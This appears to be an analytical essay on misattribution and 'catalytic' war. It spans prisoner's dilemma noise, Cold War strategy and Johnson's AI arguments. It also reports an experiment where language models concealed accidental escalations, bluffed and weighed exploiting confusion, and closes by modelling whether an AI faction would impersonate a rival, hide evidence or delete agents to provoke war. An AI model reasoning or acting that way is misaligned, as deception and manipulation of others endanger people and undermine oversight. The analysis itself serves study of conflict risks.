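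If both players forgive a third of attacks, an accidental attack leads to about three rounds of conflict instead of 150. With an error rate of 1%, each player averages about 2.97 points.

Contrition works slightly faster. If B attacks by accident, A retaliates once. B knows it was at fault, so it cooperates and does not strike back, and peace returns in the following round. They average about 2.98. Two Pavlov players would also return to peace quickly, but only after a round in which both attack. With these payoffs, they would average about 2.95.

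Wu and Axelrod find that generosity is highly effective against players that have not adapted to noise. If the other players have adapted, contrition restores cooperation even faster. Their paper, *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, deals with errors in carrying out a decision, where the player at fault can know what it did. Mistaking the solar storm for an attack was a different kind of error, because the Soviet Union had done nothing to be contrite about.

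Contrition can even fail completely when the error is in what A sees. Suppose that B cooperates but A believes that B has attacked.

1. A attacks in return and considers this justified. B sees an attack for no reason.
2. B attacks in return and also considers this justified. A thinks it has already settled the score, so it sees a new and unprovoked attack.
3. A attacks again, and the cycle continues.

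Each player considers itself the victim, so neither sees a reason to accept punishment. A generous player can still end the feud, because it does not need to know who made the mistake.

How much forgiveness is safe also depends on how much an attacker gains. If a successful attack earned 5.5 points instead of 5, the safe rate of forgiveness would fall from one-third to one-sixth, and at 6 points it would be zero. Offence dominance could therefore make forgiveness unsafe in the conditions where mistakes would be most dangerous.

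The game is also less destructive than a real conflict, because both players survive every round. A faction with four data centres could not survive a feud of 150 rounds, and one mistaken strike might do damage that later cooperation could not repair.

### Attacks disguised as accidents

If A tried to forgive only accidents and always punish deliberate attacks, B would have a reason to make its attacks look accidental, for example by blaming a faulty storage clean-up. Suppose a disguised attack fools A with probability q. B still gains 2 points from the attack and expects to lose 3 × (1 − q), so B gains on average whenever q is greater than one-third. To discourage such attacks, A would have to see through at least two in every three.

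A can judge B's incidents together. If B's agents have a genuine accident in 1% of rounds, the chance of five or more accidents in 100 rounds is less than 0.5%. Five supposed accidents would therefore suggest that B was attacking or had become much more careless. But a patient attacker could attack less often than this, and a single disguised attack may be enough if it destroys something A cannot replace.

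B's apology would be weak evidence, for the same reason that its denial was. An honest party would apologise for an accident, but so would an attacker that expected A to forgive accidents. An apology would be more convincing if B also took a loss, for instance by paying for the damage or accepting a retaliatory strike without responding, as a contrite player does.

### How language models treated accidents in a simulated war

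A recent experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) gave language models many chances to mistake an accident for aggression. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

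A turn worked as follows.

1. Each model assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do.
3. It announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. If the action involved at least a nuclear threat, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of making it one to three steps more severe. The affected model learned that this was an accident. Its opponent saw only the more severe action.

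Payne built unintended escalation into the game. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever did. Some instead considered how to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably.

Payne reports that the opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. After an accident on Claude's side, for example, GPT-5.2 concluded that its opponent was consistently biased toward escalation and gave unreliable signals. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. He illustrates the finding with quotations but does not report how often the models considered the possibility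 of an accident or ruled it out.

The hostile interpretation may also have been more reasonable than it looks. By Payne's figures, the models' actions went clearly beyond their announced intentions about 105 times. The tournament had only 46 accidents, so they could explain at most 44% of these escalations, and the rest were deliberate. An opponent that always assumed intent would therefore have been right more often than not. Still, a risk of error possibly that high is far too large to ignore, particularly when the response might be a nuclear strike.

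The design also pushed the models toward suspicion. Each leader's briefing described the opponent as dangerous, in one case as erratic and prone to dramatic gestures. The simulation reminded the models of major escalations that went beyond an opponent's stated intent, under a heading that called them past deceptions. The models could not see when an opponent's escalation was accidental, so a severe accident could apparently be listed as a deception. Payne did not run a comparison without these prompts, so the experiment cannot show how suspicious the models would have been without them.

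The models differed in how much escalation they expected from their opponents. On a scale where all-out nuclear war was 1,000, Gemini overestimated the severity of its opponents' next action by an average of 55 points and Claude by 6, while GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43. If AI factions used different models, the same ambiguous event might alarm one faction and reassure another.

Gemini and Claude reacted differently to a scenario in which both sides received intelligence that their opponent was about to launch a nuclear first strike. Gemini interpreted its opponent's repeated warnings as cover for final preparations and chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. In another game, Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could itself cause a nuclear war. It began by returning its forces to their original positions and eventually won. Each example is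 a single game, so neither establishes how the model usually behaves.

Time pressure may matter more than a model's usual caution. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In two games, accidents turned severe actions it had chosen into all-out nuclear war. It had described one of these actions as strictly limited to military targets. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

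A contrite player could have announced an accident and accepted a loss to restore trust. The models never admitted an accident, and they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their most conciliatory move, which they made 45 times, was to return their forces to their positions before the crisis. An admission might not have worked, because the models often bluffed and a deliberate attacker could also have claimed an accident.

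### What other experiments add

Payne cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the wording of the scenario strongly influenced them. Both studies tested much older models, and newer ones have also replaced the three in Payne's tournament.

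Payne also describes a 2025 study he did with Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which proved disastrous against hostile opponents. A forgiving AI faction would therefore have to expect some rivals to take advantage of it.

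In Anthropic's test with three copies of one model, the escalation stopped once the agents worked out that nobody was hostile. In Payne's games, the only player that knew about an accident kept it secret. The comparison suggests that models can correct a hostile interpretation if they learn about the innocent cause, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

None of these experiments tests misattribution between AI systems directly. Payne's games had two players, so a model always knew who had escalated and could be wrong only about why. The same was true of Anthropic's agents. Neither experiment shows whether a model would blame a rival for a power failure or a break-in by humans.

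A direct test would need at least three players and several possible causes for the same damage, including an accident, a human intruder and a rival's attack. Researchers could show a model the evidence, ask it how likely each cause was and let it decide whether to retaliate. Because they would know the true cause in every run, they could check how well calibrated the model's estimates were. They could also give the model a deadline in half of the runs and see whether its estimates became less accurate or it retaliated on weaker evidence.

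## Catalytic war: when a third party starts it

Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic" for a war between two parties started by a third that could profit from it. In chemistry, a catalyst sets off or speeds up a reaction between other substances and is still there afterwards. Payne's tournament had no third player in a position to profit this way.

### How strategists defined it

The political scientist Arthur Lee Burns wrote *The Rationale of Catalytic War* in 1959. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the idea in an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He defined a catalytic war as one that a third party deliberately starts between the two major powers for its own reasons. In the version people usually discussed, the third, fourth or fifth strongest country gets the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places.

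The simplest method would be an anonymous nuclear strike. Suppose a third country fires a missile at an American city from a submarine that nobody can identify. The Soviet Union is the obvious suspect, so the United States retaliates against it, and the Soviet Union strikes back.

In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), Egypt bombs Washington in Russian-made planes and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Schelling (1960) retells the plot in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* to show how sketchily people imagined the start of a nuclear war. The Americans misattribute the attack, but Egypt is responding to British and American moves against Cairo and has no plan to set the superpowers against each other.

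Kahn thought a desperate country was more likely than an ambitious one to start a catalytic war. If India were losing a war against China, it might decide that an American attack on China and Russia would solve its problem, and that any way to cause one was as good as another. Or China, under heavy pressure over Taiwan, might tell Russia that it was going to attack the United States the next day, and that Russia might as well join in because the Americans would strike it anyway.

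China disguises nothing in this second example. It relies on the Americans to treat two communist allies as one enemy.

Kahn also suggested a wider definition, which would include any military or diplomatic method of drawing larger nations into a conflict or widening it. He counted the First World War as catalytic under this definition, since he thought Serbia and Austria had set it off. The narrower definition is more useful, because the wider one would also include a country openly asking an ally for help in a war.

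Kobe (1962) devoted a journal article, *A theory of catalytic war*, to the subject, but other strategists gave it little space. Kahn listed five ways a nuclear war could begin, roughly in order of probability, and put catalytic war last. The other four were accidents, contests of nerve in which neither side backs down, deliberate calculation, and escalation from a smaller conflict. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, observed that people added catalytic war to such lists as an afterthought, and argued that escalation was by far the most important case. But the idea survived, and Henry Rowen, a former president of RAND, wrote a chapter on it for *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, a 1985 book about how a nuclear war might start.

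Catalytic war comes last on Kahn's list, but that does not make the risk negligible. Kahn doubted that the chance of an accidental war was above 1 in 10 a year, but thought even 1 in 100 would be unsatisfactory. At 1 in 100 a year, the chance of at least one war in fifty years is about 40%. Even if a catalytic war is several times less likely, it could still be worth preventing.

### What a provocateur needs

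A provocateur that wants to start a war with a disguised attack needs five things.

1. It must have a motive for wanting the war.
2. Its act must be severe enough for the victim to consider going to war.
3. The victim must have a believable false culprit to blame.
4. The victim must respond before it finds out the truth.
5. The provocateur must survive the war in good enough shape to benefit from it.

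The plan fails if any one of these is missing. Suppose a country has a motive and thinks it has an 80% chance of carrying out a severe enough attack. If it succeeds, there is a 50% chance that the victim will blame the intended culprit. If that happens, there is a 30% chance that the victim will go to war before discovering its mistake. The provocateur then has a 50% chance of coming through the war well. Multiplying these figures gives a 6% chance of success.

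If a much better disguise led the victim to blame the intended scapegoat 90% of the time instead of 50%, the plan would still work only 11% of the time. So anyone who argues that a new technology has made catalytic war likely has to show that it improves the provocateur's chances at several of these steps, or that it reduces the consequences of failure enough for the provocateur to try again.

### Why many strategists thought it unworkable

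Kahn first questioned the motive, finding it hard to believe that a country would take such a risk just to rise in the international ranking. Suppose moving up two places is worth 10 to the provocateur, while exposure would mean a loss of 100, because a superpower that had lost a city would probably destroy it. With a 6% chance of success, the provocateur's expected gain is 0.6, so the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 0.6%.

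Now suppose the desperate country is already losing a war and expects to lose 90 in it. Exposure would add only 10 to its losses, while a successful provocation would save it 90. The same 6% chance of success is now worth 5.4, so the country could accept a chance of exposure as high as 54%. This is a reason to take Kahn's second version more seriously than the first. It also fits Pool's account of escalation, in which a losing side tries to change the terms of the fight unless that would leave it even worse off.

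A nuclear explosion would certainly have been severe enough. But when Kahn was writing, only the two superpowers and two American allies, Britain and France, had tested nuclear weapons. Some people feared the spread of nuclear weapons partly because it would give ambitious countries the means to start a catalytic war. A lesser act would have been easier to carry out but much less likely to work. Kahn thought an attack by a single plane was very unlikely to start a war.

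A small act could do more damage if it started a chain of reactions. Kahn saw this as the greatest danger from false alarms. One side gets an ambiguous warning and sends up its bombers so that they will not be caught on the ground. The other side sees the bombers, thinks an attack may be coming and launches its own. The first side takes this as confirmation that the warning was real. Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet representative, told the UN Security Council in April 1958 that if Soviet planes responded to radar blips as American planes did, the two air fleets would meet somewhere over the Arctic and each would conclude that the other was attacking. A third party trying to provoke a war this way might only need to produce the first radar blip.

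During the Cold War, each superpower had one main enemy with the means to attack it, so that enemy would have been the obvious suspect in any attack. But one or two explosions would not have looked much like a Soviet first strike, which would have tried to destroy the American bombers before they could retaliate. Kahn imagined the Soviets firing six missiles at each of 50 bomber bases, with each missile having an even chance of working. Each base would have had a 1 in 64 chance of surviving, and the chance that none survived would have been about 46%. (Kahn calls it better than even, which is slightly too high.) No third country could have staged an attack like that. If a city had been destroyed but every bomber base was intact, the Americans would have had the same reason for doubt that Petrov had when he saw only five missiles.

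This argument is weaker in a crisis. Kahn also imagined a nuclear power destroying two or three of an opponent's cities to make it stop interfering. If the Soviet Union had just threatened such an attack, the Americans could easily have mistaken a third party's bomb for it.

Kahn considered his other objection more important. He expected the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt systems that reacted slowly and had many stops before all-out war, which would leave time to find the real culprit. That time matters because, in Schelling's view, accidents and mischief can lead to war only by prompting somebody to decide on it. A government that would lose nothing by striking an hour later can wait for better evidence. If it fears that the enemy is about to strike first, starting a war can seem more cautious than waiting and suffering a worse one.

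A provocateur's chance of success therefore depended on the weapons of the time. The American bomber force had only 18 bases in 1950 and no proper warning system. Kahn thought that in 1951 a handful of Soviet planes with a few atomic bombs might have destroyed most of the force within hours. A country in that position cannot safely wait. Missiles on submarines made waiting safer because an attacker could not easily find and destroy them.

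Pool gave another reason to doubt that the victim would respond with all-out war. He argued that governments escalate when doing so improves their military position, and that a superpower probably wouldn't gain from attacking the other's homeland, even if it was losing a limited nuclear war. The losing side would be more likely to limit its losses. But he was thinking of wars fought outside both countries, so his argument applies less well to a bomb on an American city.

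The suspect might also attack first because it expects to be blamed. In one of Kahn's examples, an American submarine accidentally fires missiles at the United States. The American government knows what happened, but the Soviet Union sees the explosions, may expect the Americans to blame it, and might attack first to be safe. The Americans cannot tell how much the Soviets have seen, so they may feel pressure to attack before the Soviets do. An anonymous strike could have the same effect. The United States could correctly suspect a third country and still end up at war with the Soviet Union, because the Soviets did not believe that the Americans suspected anyone else.

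Even a provocateur that nobody suspected would have had trouble surviving the war. Kahn wrote that the effects of large hydrogen bombs were extremely widespread and sometimes hard to predict. A country that traded with the superpowers, belonged to an alliance or lay downwind of a target could not count on escaping the war. Being the strongest country left would also be worth less if the war had ruined much of the world.

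No catalytic nuclear war happened, which is some evidence for the sceptics, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone tried to start one. If no government ever wanted such a war, its absence shows only that the motive was missing. Even ten failed attempts would not prove that the method was hopeless, since a plan with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

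### Johnson's argument that AI makes it more plausible

Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, acknowledges that many people considered the Cold War idea of catalytic war unworkable. He argues that a third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to start one, because it can use cyber operations and disinformation to make two nuclear powers use theirs. Deceiving them may be easier than acquiring a bomb. He returned to the argument in his book *AI and the Bomb*. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), an enthusiastic review of the book in Arms Control Today, adds that countries without nuclear weapons therefore matter to nuclear stability if they have offensive AI.

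In a summary for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, Johnson identifies three developments that could help a provocateur.

- Commanders receive more data than they can check. The US Air Force has described how the amount, speed and variety of the data all increase, along with the share that is noise. People under this kind of pressure tend to rely on quick intuition, and in a crisis they expect the worst of their opponent.
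- States are automating more of the systems that warn of an attack and control nuclear weapons. Operators may trust these systems too much and overlook a false alarm.
- AI makes it cheaper to fabricate video, audio and images of events that never took place.

He illustrates the danger with three fictional scenarios. In one, a non-state group attacks two nuclear rivals and makes each believe that the other did it. In another, someone floods social media with fake satellite images of a country's mobile missile launchers on the move, and its rival strikes before it can check them. In the last, a state hires hackers to fake a video of a rival's commanders plotting to attack another country. The hackers slip the video into that country's intelligence systems, and that country attacks.

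Johnson's strongest point may be that far more actors could try to start a catalytic war. A small group has no cities to lose if someone exposes it. If it also has what he calls an "apocalyptic worldview", it may not care whether it survives the war.

A fake video, however, is a much weaker reason for war than a destroyed city. Suppose the provocateur does not care about surviving, and a fabrication has a 5% chance of making the victim consider war. Suppose also that a victim considering war blames the intended culprit 90% of the time, and then attacks before learning the truth half the time. The chance of a war is then about 2%, lower than the 6% for the nuclear strike in the earlier example.

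But a fabrication is easy enough to repeat. Thirty independent attempts at these odds would have about a 50% chance of causing at least one war. Real attempts would not be independent, because a government that had just exposed one fake would examine the next more closely. It might also start to distrust genuine messages, including reassurances from its rival.

Two of Johnson's cases show that fabricated events can spread, though he reports no military response to either. In 2014, residents of St. Mary Parish in Louisiana received fake text messages about an explosion at a chemical plant. Fake news coverage followed, and a video showed a supposed Islamic State fighter beside footage of a blast. In 2017, a video on Russian social media spread the false story that an American bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. The Louisiana hoax did not depend on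 the AI tools Johnson warns about, which suggests that AI makes an old method easier to use and more convincing.

The scenarios also leave out some checks that stopped earlier mistakes. A government that saw pictures of missile launchers online could look at its own satellite images. American radar and satellites exposed the false warning of 1979, and a provocateur would have to fool such sensors too. Johnson accepts that attacking early-warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups for now, though he expects AI to change that.

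The fake launcher movements might not make a strike look attractive either. A country moves its launchers partly to make them harder to find, so a rival that believed they had already left their bases would have less hope of destroying them. The rival would be tempted to strike mainly if it thought the missiles were about to be fired.

A provocateur who attacks both sides faces a different difficulty. Each victim has damage to show, so if they compare notes, they may realise that a third party attacked them both. Hugging Face and OpenAI solved their case this way, but two nuclear rivals in a crisis might each assume that the other had faked its damage. Johnson himself mentions that diplomats could correct a false report through a private channel, or that other AI tools could expose it. He also notes that social media can help governments verify events and spread accurate information.

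His argument is more convincing for neighbours that are already close to war. He points to India and Pakistan in 2019, when terrorist attacks, disputed territory and nuclear hints on social media brought the two countries close to catastrophe. In such a crisis, a provocateur could wait for a real terrorist attack and fabricate evidence that the other government had ordered it, rather than invent a reason for war. The countries might also have less reliable systems for checking warnings and controlling their weapons than the superpowers did.

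### The false report about Israel and Pakistan

Johnson opens his summary for the Modern War Institute with a real incident. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened a nuclear attack on Pakistan if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded by warning Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the report was fictitious.

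Johnson sees this as a modern and alarming version of catalytic war. A senior member of a nuclear-armed government reacted publicly to a made-up story before establishing whether it was true. The provocation cost almost nothing, and nobody had to break into a military computer.

The incident falls well short of a catalytic war, though, when measured against the five conditions. Johnson does not identify the report's author or show that the author wanted Israel and Pakistan to fight. The author may have invented the nuclear threat just to attract readers. The threat was also far less severe than an attack, because it depended on what Pakistan did in Syria and so left Pakistan time to respond. The report did provide a false culprit, and Asif did react before finding out the truth.

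His reaction was a warning, however, meant to prevent an attack. One person can post on Twitter in a few seconds, but a decision to use nuclear weapons would involve other people, who would presumably want more evidence than a news story. The incident is evidence that an official can be careless with a public statement, but it is little evidence of how careful Pakistan would be with its missiles.

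Asif's tweet may even have helped end the misunderstanding, because it showed the Israelis what he believed, so they could deny it. A false report that reached a government through secret intelligence would be more dangerous. The government might prepare for war without telling anyone why, and the country it suspected would not know there was anything to deny. The deepfake in Johnson's third scenario would work this way.

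The two countries were not in a military crisis with each other. A sceptic can say that this is why nothing happened, so a provocateur would have needed much more than a website. Johnson could answer that the same story might have caused much more alarm between India and Pakistan in 2019. This one incident, which drew a mild response, can't settle the question because there is no comparable case from a crisis.

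### Accidents, proxy wars and other strategies

A provocateur intends a catalytic war, while an accidental war is intended by no one, but the two countries that fight may not be able to tell the difference. Johnson describes a third party's deliberate act as a possible cause of an "accidental" nuclear confrontation, which makes sense from the combatants' point of view, since neither planned it. Schelling also treats mischief and accidents together, since both do harm by pushing a frightened government into a hasty decision.

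If crises take up 1% of the time, only about one accident in a hundred will happen during a crisis, unless crises make accidents more likely. A provocateur, however, can wait for a crisis before attacking. It can also study the safeguards that caught earlier false alarms and design its attack to get past them. A warning system's good record with accidents therefore doesn't prove that it would cope with a provocateur.

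*Red Alert*, a novel that both Kahn and Schelling discuss, falls between the two categories. An American general believes that war with the Soviet Union is inevitable, and that his country will fight it on bad terms unless he forces his country to attack first, so he gets round the safeguards against unauthorised attacks. Kahn lists this under accidental war, presumably because neither government wants it. But the general deliberately tries to cause the war, as a provocateur would. Unlike an ordinary provocateur, he belongs to one of the two sides, so the Soviet Union would correctly identify the attacking bombers as American but wrongly believe that the American government had sent them.

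In a proxy war, a large country supports a smaller party against a rival or the rival's allies, and usually wants to avoid fighting the rival directly. In a catalytic war, a provocateur tries to make the large countries fight each other. A proxy war could become catalytic if the smaller party was losing and tried to drag its supporter into the fighting, like the desperate country in Kahn's example.

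The political scientist John Mearsheimer uses the term "bait and bleed" for luring two rivals into a long war that exhausts them both while the baiter stays out. His example is Catherine the Great, who told her secretary in 1791 that she was trying hard to involve Austria and Prussia in French affairs so that they would be busy and she could act freely elsewhere. This is catalytic conflict with a particular motive, and it works at least as well by encouragement as by deception. The desperate provocateur, by contrast, wants a quick rescue by one powerful country rather than a long war between its rivals.

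Mearsheimer distinguishes this from "bloodletting", in which a country tries to prolong a war that its rivals started on their own. In 1941 Harry Truman, then a senator, suggested helping whichever of Germany and the Soviet Union was losing so that they would kill as many of each other as possible. This would not have been catalytic, because the two countries were already at war.

In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), Vipin Narang uses the word "catalytic" in yet another sense. A country with a catalytic posture hints that it may reveal or prepare its nuclear weapons so that a powerful patron, usually the United States, will step in to help it. Narang finds this posture in the histories of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. The country wants protection, which the patron may provide by persuading both sides to stop fighting. The patron has to know who is making the threat, whereas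 a provocateur using a false flag has to hide its identity. The posture could still lead to a catalytic war if the patron's intervention brought in a rival power, but that would be a failure of the strategy unless the country had wanted it.

### When the provocateur tells the truth

A war can be catalytic without a false flag or an invented threat. Suppose C obtains a genuine document in which B's commanders describe how they would attack A, and gives it to A unaltered, hoping that A will attack B. If A attacks because of the document, the war is catalytic because C deliberately caused a war between two others.

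If C had passed on the same document only to help A defend itself, that would have been a warning, even if A responded by starting a war. The difference is C's purpose, which A may never learn.

C can mislead A without saying anything false by showing it a real plan for B to attack A. Military staffs routinely write plans for wars that their governments do not intend to fight. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B intends to attack. The chance that such a plan exists is 90% if B intends to attack and 60% if it does not. Under Bayes' rule, seeing the plan should raise A's estimate only to 14%. But if A does not know how common such plans are and thinks an innocent B would have only a 5% chance of having one, its estimate rises to 67%. To encourage this mistake, C only needs to leave out the other plans in B's files.

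Authenticating the document would not protect A from this error, because the document would pass and A might become more confident. A would have to ask what else C had seen and why C chose this document.

Britain did something similar in 1917, when it gave the United States a German telegram it had intercepted and decoded, hoping to bring the Americans into the First World War against Germany. In the telegram, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war. Zimmermann admitted that the telegram was genuine. The United States declared war in April.

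The case fits Kahn's wider definition, because Britain drew a larger country into the conflict. It fits the narrower one less well, because Britain was already fighting Germany and looking for an ally, so it was hardly an outsider setting two others against each other. The telegram was also not the only cause of America's decision to enter the war. Pool attributes America's entry to Germany's submarine campaign, and if he is right, the United States might have gone to war without the telegram.

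## Whether an AI system would provoke a war between two others

Britain was already at war when it tried to bring the United States into the First World War, so its motive was obvious. An AI faction at peace would need another reason to set two rivals against each other. The argument that C might provoke a war between A and B rests on five premises.

1. C gains if A and B weaken each other.
2. C can imitate one of them.
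3. The victim will believe the imitation and respond with force.
4. C will probably escape discovery.
5. C has no better option.

C acts on what it believes, so even a false premise could lead to an attack if C thought it was true.

### What C would gain

Suppose A, B and C each have 100 units of computing power. If A and B destroy half of each other's units, C ends up with twice as much as either of them without having fought.

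But the war could also damage C. In the example, all three factions use the same networks and data centres, and they would probably depend on the same power grids and chip factories. If C lost 45 units in the war, it would have 55 against its rivals' 50 and would have gained very little.

One side might also win outright. If A defeated B, lost 20 units in the fighting and captured 60 of B's, it would have 140. C would then face a rival stronger than itself, without B to keep that rival in check.

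C could reduce these risks by keeping copies of itself elsewhere and choosing two evenly matched rivals, but its lead still might not last. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), language models played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. The other players' attitudes to a power typically worsened as its army grew. If A and B survived their war, C's new strength might give them a reason to unite against it.

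The premise is most plausible when peace is dangerous for C. If A and B were about to join forces and shut C down, C might prefer a war between them, even if it lost half its own computing power. C would then be in the position of Kahn's desperate country, which was losing a war and had little left to lose.

### Whether A would fall for it

C may find it hard to imitate B convincingly, since one inconsistency could expose the forgery, as the copied header in Olympic Destroyer did. But C only has to deceive A until A strikes.

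A capable victim would expect such tricks. If A seriously suspects C, evidence that could be copied may never be enough on its own to convince A of B's guilt and make it retaliate. A would probably also distrust anything C told it. *Age of LLM* (2026) had 15 language models play 54 matches of a two-player war game. The models sent each other many diplomatic messages but almost never trusted them, and a player accepted a peace offer only once.

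But distrust may not protect A. If A believes nobody, it will not believe B's denial either. A might even attack B without believing C's story, because it fears what B is about to do.

### How a message could work without deceiving anyone

Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, study a provocateur that sends a public message when both sides know who sent it and what the sender wants. The message can make both sides more aggressive, even though it does no damage and commits nobody to anything.

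In the model, A and B decide at the same time whether to attack or stay peaceful. Each has its own cost of attacking, which the other doesn't know. Suppose each cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. Attacking a peaceful rival brings a gain of 2, and staying peaceful while the rival attacks brings a loss of 6. A's payoffs are as follows, and B's work the same way.

| | B attacks | B stays peaceful |
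|---|---|---|
| A attacks | −A's cost | 2 − A's cost |
| A stays peaceful | −6 | 0 |

If A thinks B will attack with probability p, A does better by attacking when its cost is below 2 + 4p. A faction with a cost below 2 therefore always attacks, and one with a cost above 6 never does. Between these limits, a faction attacks only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to attack. Without any message, each side attacks when its cost is below 3.33, which happens a third of the time, so both attack 11% of the time.

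Now C enters. It knows A's cost but not B's, and it wants A to attack.

1. C sends its message only if A is wavering, which means that A would normally stay peaceful but would attack if it expected more aggression from B. With these numbers, A wavers if its cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4.
2. B sees the message and concludes that A is wavering and will now attack. B therefore attacks too unless its own cost is above 6, so the chance that B attacks is 60%.
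3. A can work this out. Against a 60% chance of attack, A does better to attack if its cost is below 4.4, which is true of every wavering A.

Neither side has made a mistake, because each expects the other to attack and is likely to be right.

C's silence also does harm, because B learns from it that A is not wavering. If A were wavering, it would have stayed peaceful without C, so B now has more reason to expect an attack and attacks 35% of the time instead of 33%. Overall, the chance that both sides attack rises from 11% to 18%. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the provocateur leaves A and B worse off whatever their costs are.

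A and B cannot simply agree to ignore the message, because B learns something true about A from it. A could promise to stay peaceful, but this would prove little, since every player wants its rival to be peaceful whatever it plans to do itself. Leaders who ignore a provocation may also look weak and lose power. An AI faction has no voters, but it might worry that other factions would see it as an easy target.

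The message has no effect if a player gains more by attacking a peaceful rival than it would lose by staying peaceful under attack. In that case, a player that expects aggression tends to back down, so anything that made B more aggressive would make A more peaceful, which is the opposite of what C wants. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) uses a bargaining model to show that players behave this way if a conflict would be very damaging or if moving first brings only a small advantage. C's message is therefore most dangerous where the incentive to strike first is already substantial.

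C also has to know A well. If it misjudges A, its message may lead B to attack while A stays peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström find that a provocateur that does not know A's cost is more likely to benefit when tensions are already high.

The model fits catalytic conflict imperfectly, because its provocateur, C, wants A to attack but prefers B to stay peaceful. If C openly wanted both to attack, it would send the message every time. B would then learn nothing about A from the message and would have no reason to react to it.

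A provocation that also harmed C could solve this problem for C. With the numbers above, if A is going to attack anyway, provoking B raises the chance of a war from 35% to 60%. If A is wavering, it raises the chance from zero to 60%. So if the harm to C equaled between 25% and 60% of what the war was worth to it, C would provoke B only when A was wavering, and B could again learn something from the provocation. A real cyberattack might do C that much harm because of the risk of exposure. Baliga and Sjöström do not examine a provocateur of this kind, but they show that their results survive if messages moderately reduce the sender's payoff.

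They illustrate the model with an example from December 2001, when militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, attacked the Indian Parliament. Pakistan's president had sent troops to the Afghan border and was trying to suppress militant groups at home. When India mobilised for war after the attack, he moved the troops to the Indian border. They argue that such conflicts suit the ISI partly because fighting India relieves pressure on extremists the agency supports.

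Correct attribution does not always prevent this. After the 2008 Mumbai attack, Indian officials clearly distinguished the ISI from Pakistan's civilian government, which they thought was not involved, but tensions still rose. Baliga and Sjöström note that a provocateur has even more power if the other side cannot tell the provocateur's actions from those of the country's leaders. A would have this difficulty if some of B's agents attacked it without orders.

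C could therefore succeed without imitating anyone, so refuting the premise about imitation does not refute the whole argument. But in the model, C must instead find two rivals that already fear each other and a moment when one of them is undecided.

### Discovery and better options

If A and B fight and C comes out ahead, the survivors have good reason to suspect C. They may investigate for years, and if C provoked the war, it would have to hide that for as long as they do. All the agents that took part in the plot would have to keep the secret too, or C would have to delete them and their records.

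However, a war might destroy the evidence and leave A and B too weak to punish C. This helps C only if the war happens. If the plot fails, C faces two intact rivals that may discover what it tried to do.

C may also do better by bargaining with A and B than by provoking a war. Baliga and Sjöström call war a highly inefficient way to divide contested resources, so the parties should in principle be able to find a bargain that leaves them all better off. Suppose A and B would each lose 100 in a war, and C's plan has a 10% chance of starting one. A and B together then expect to lose 20. If C expects to gain 2 from the plan, all three would benefit if A and B paid C a total of 5 to drop it.

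To get this payment, C would have to admit that it was considering an attack. A and B might attack C instead of paying, or they might pay and then face the same demand next year. It would be easier for C to trade with them, ally with one of them or quietly build more data centres while A and B remained at peace. These alternatives are less attractive if C's rivals are growing faster than it is, or if C expects them to break any deal once they are strong enough.

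### C's calculation

Let q be the chance that C's provocation leads to the war, G what C gains from that war and H the harm the war does to C. Let d be the chance that others expose C, and D what it loses if they do. If the alternative is worth nothing to C, it should provoke the war only if

q(G − H) > dD.

With q = 0.1 and d = 0.5, G − H must be more than five times D. If C would lose all 100 units of its computing power on exposure, the war would have to bring it a net gain of more than 500 units, but A and B have only 200 between them.

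The result changes if C has little to lose. If exposure would lower C's payoff by only another 10 units, a net gain of 51 would be enough. Better odds also reduce the net gain C needs. With q = 0.4 and d = 0.1, G − H has to exceed only a quarter of D.

The result changes little if a successful provocation leaves A and B too weak to punish C. C would then suffer the loss D only after a failed attempt, but with q = 0.1, nine attempts in ten fail, so the net gain would still have to be more than 4.5 times D.

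Repeated attempts don't help C either. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of starting the war, a 50% chance of exposing C and a 40% chance of doing neither. If C continues until it starts the war or is exposed, it has a 17% chance of starting the war and an 83% chance of exposure, which is the same one-to-five ratio as for a single attempt. Repetition is attractive only to a provocateur that is hard to catch or would lose nothing by being exposed.

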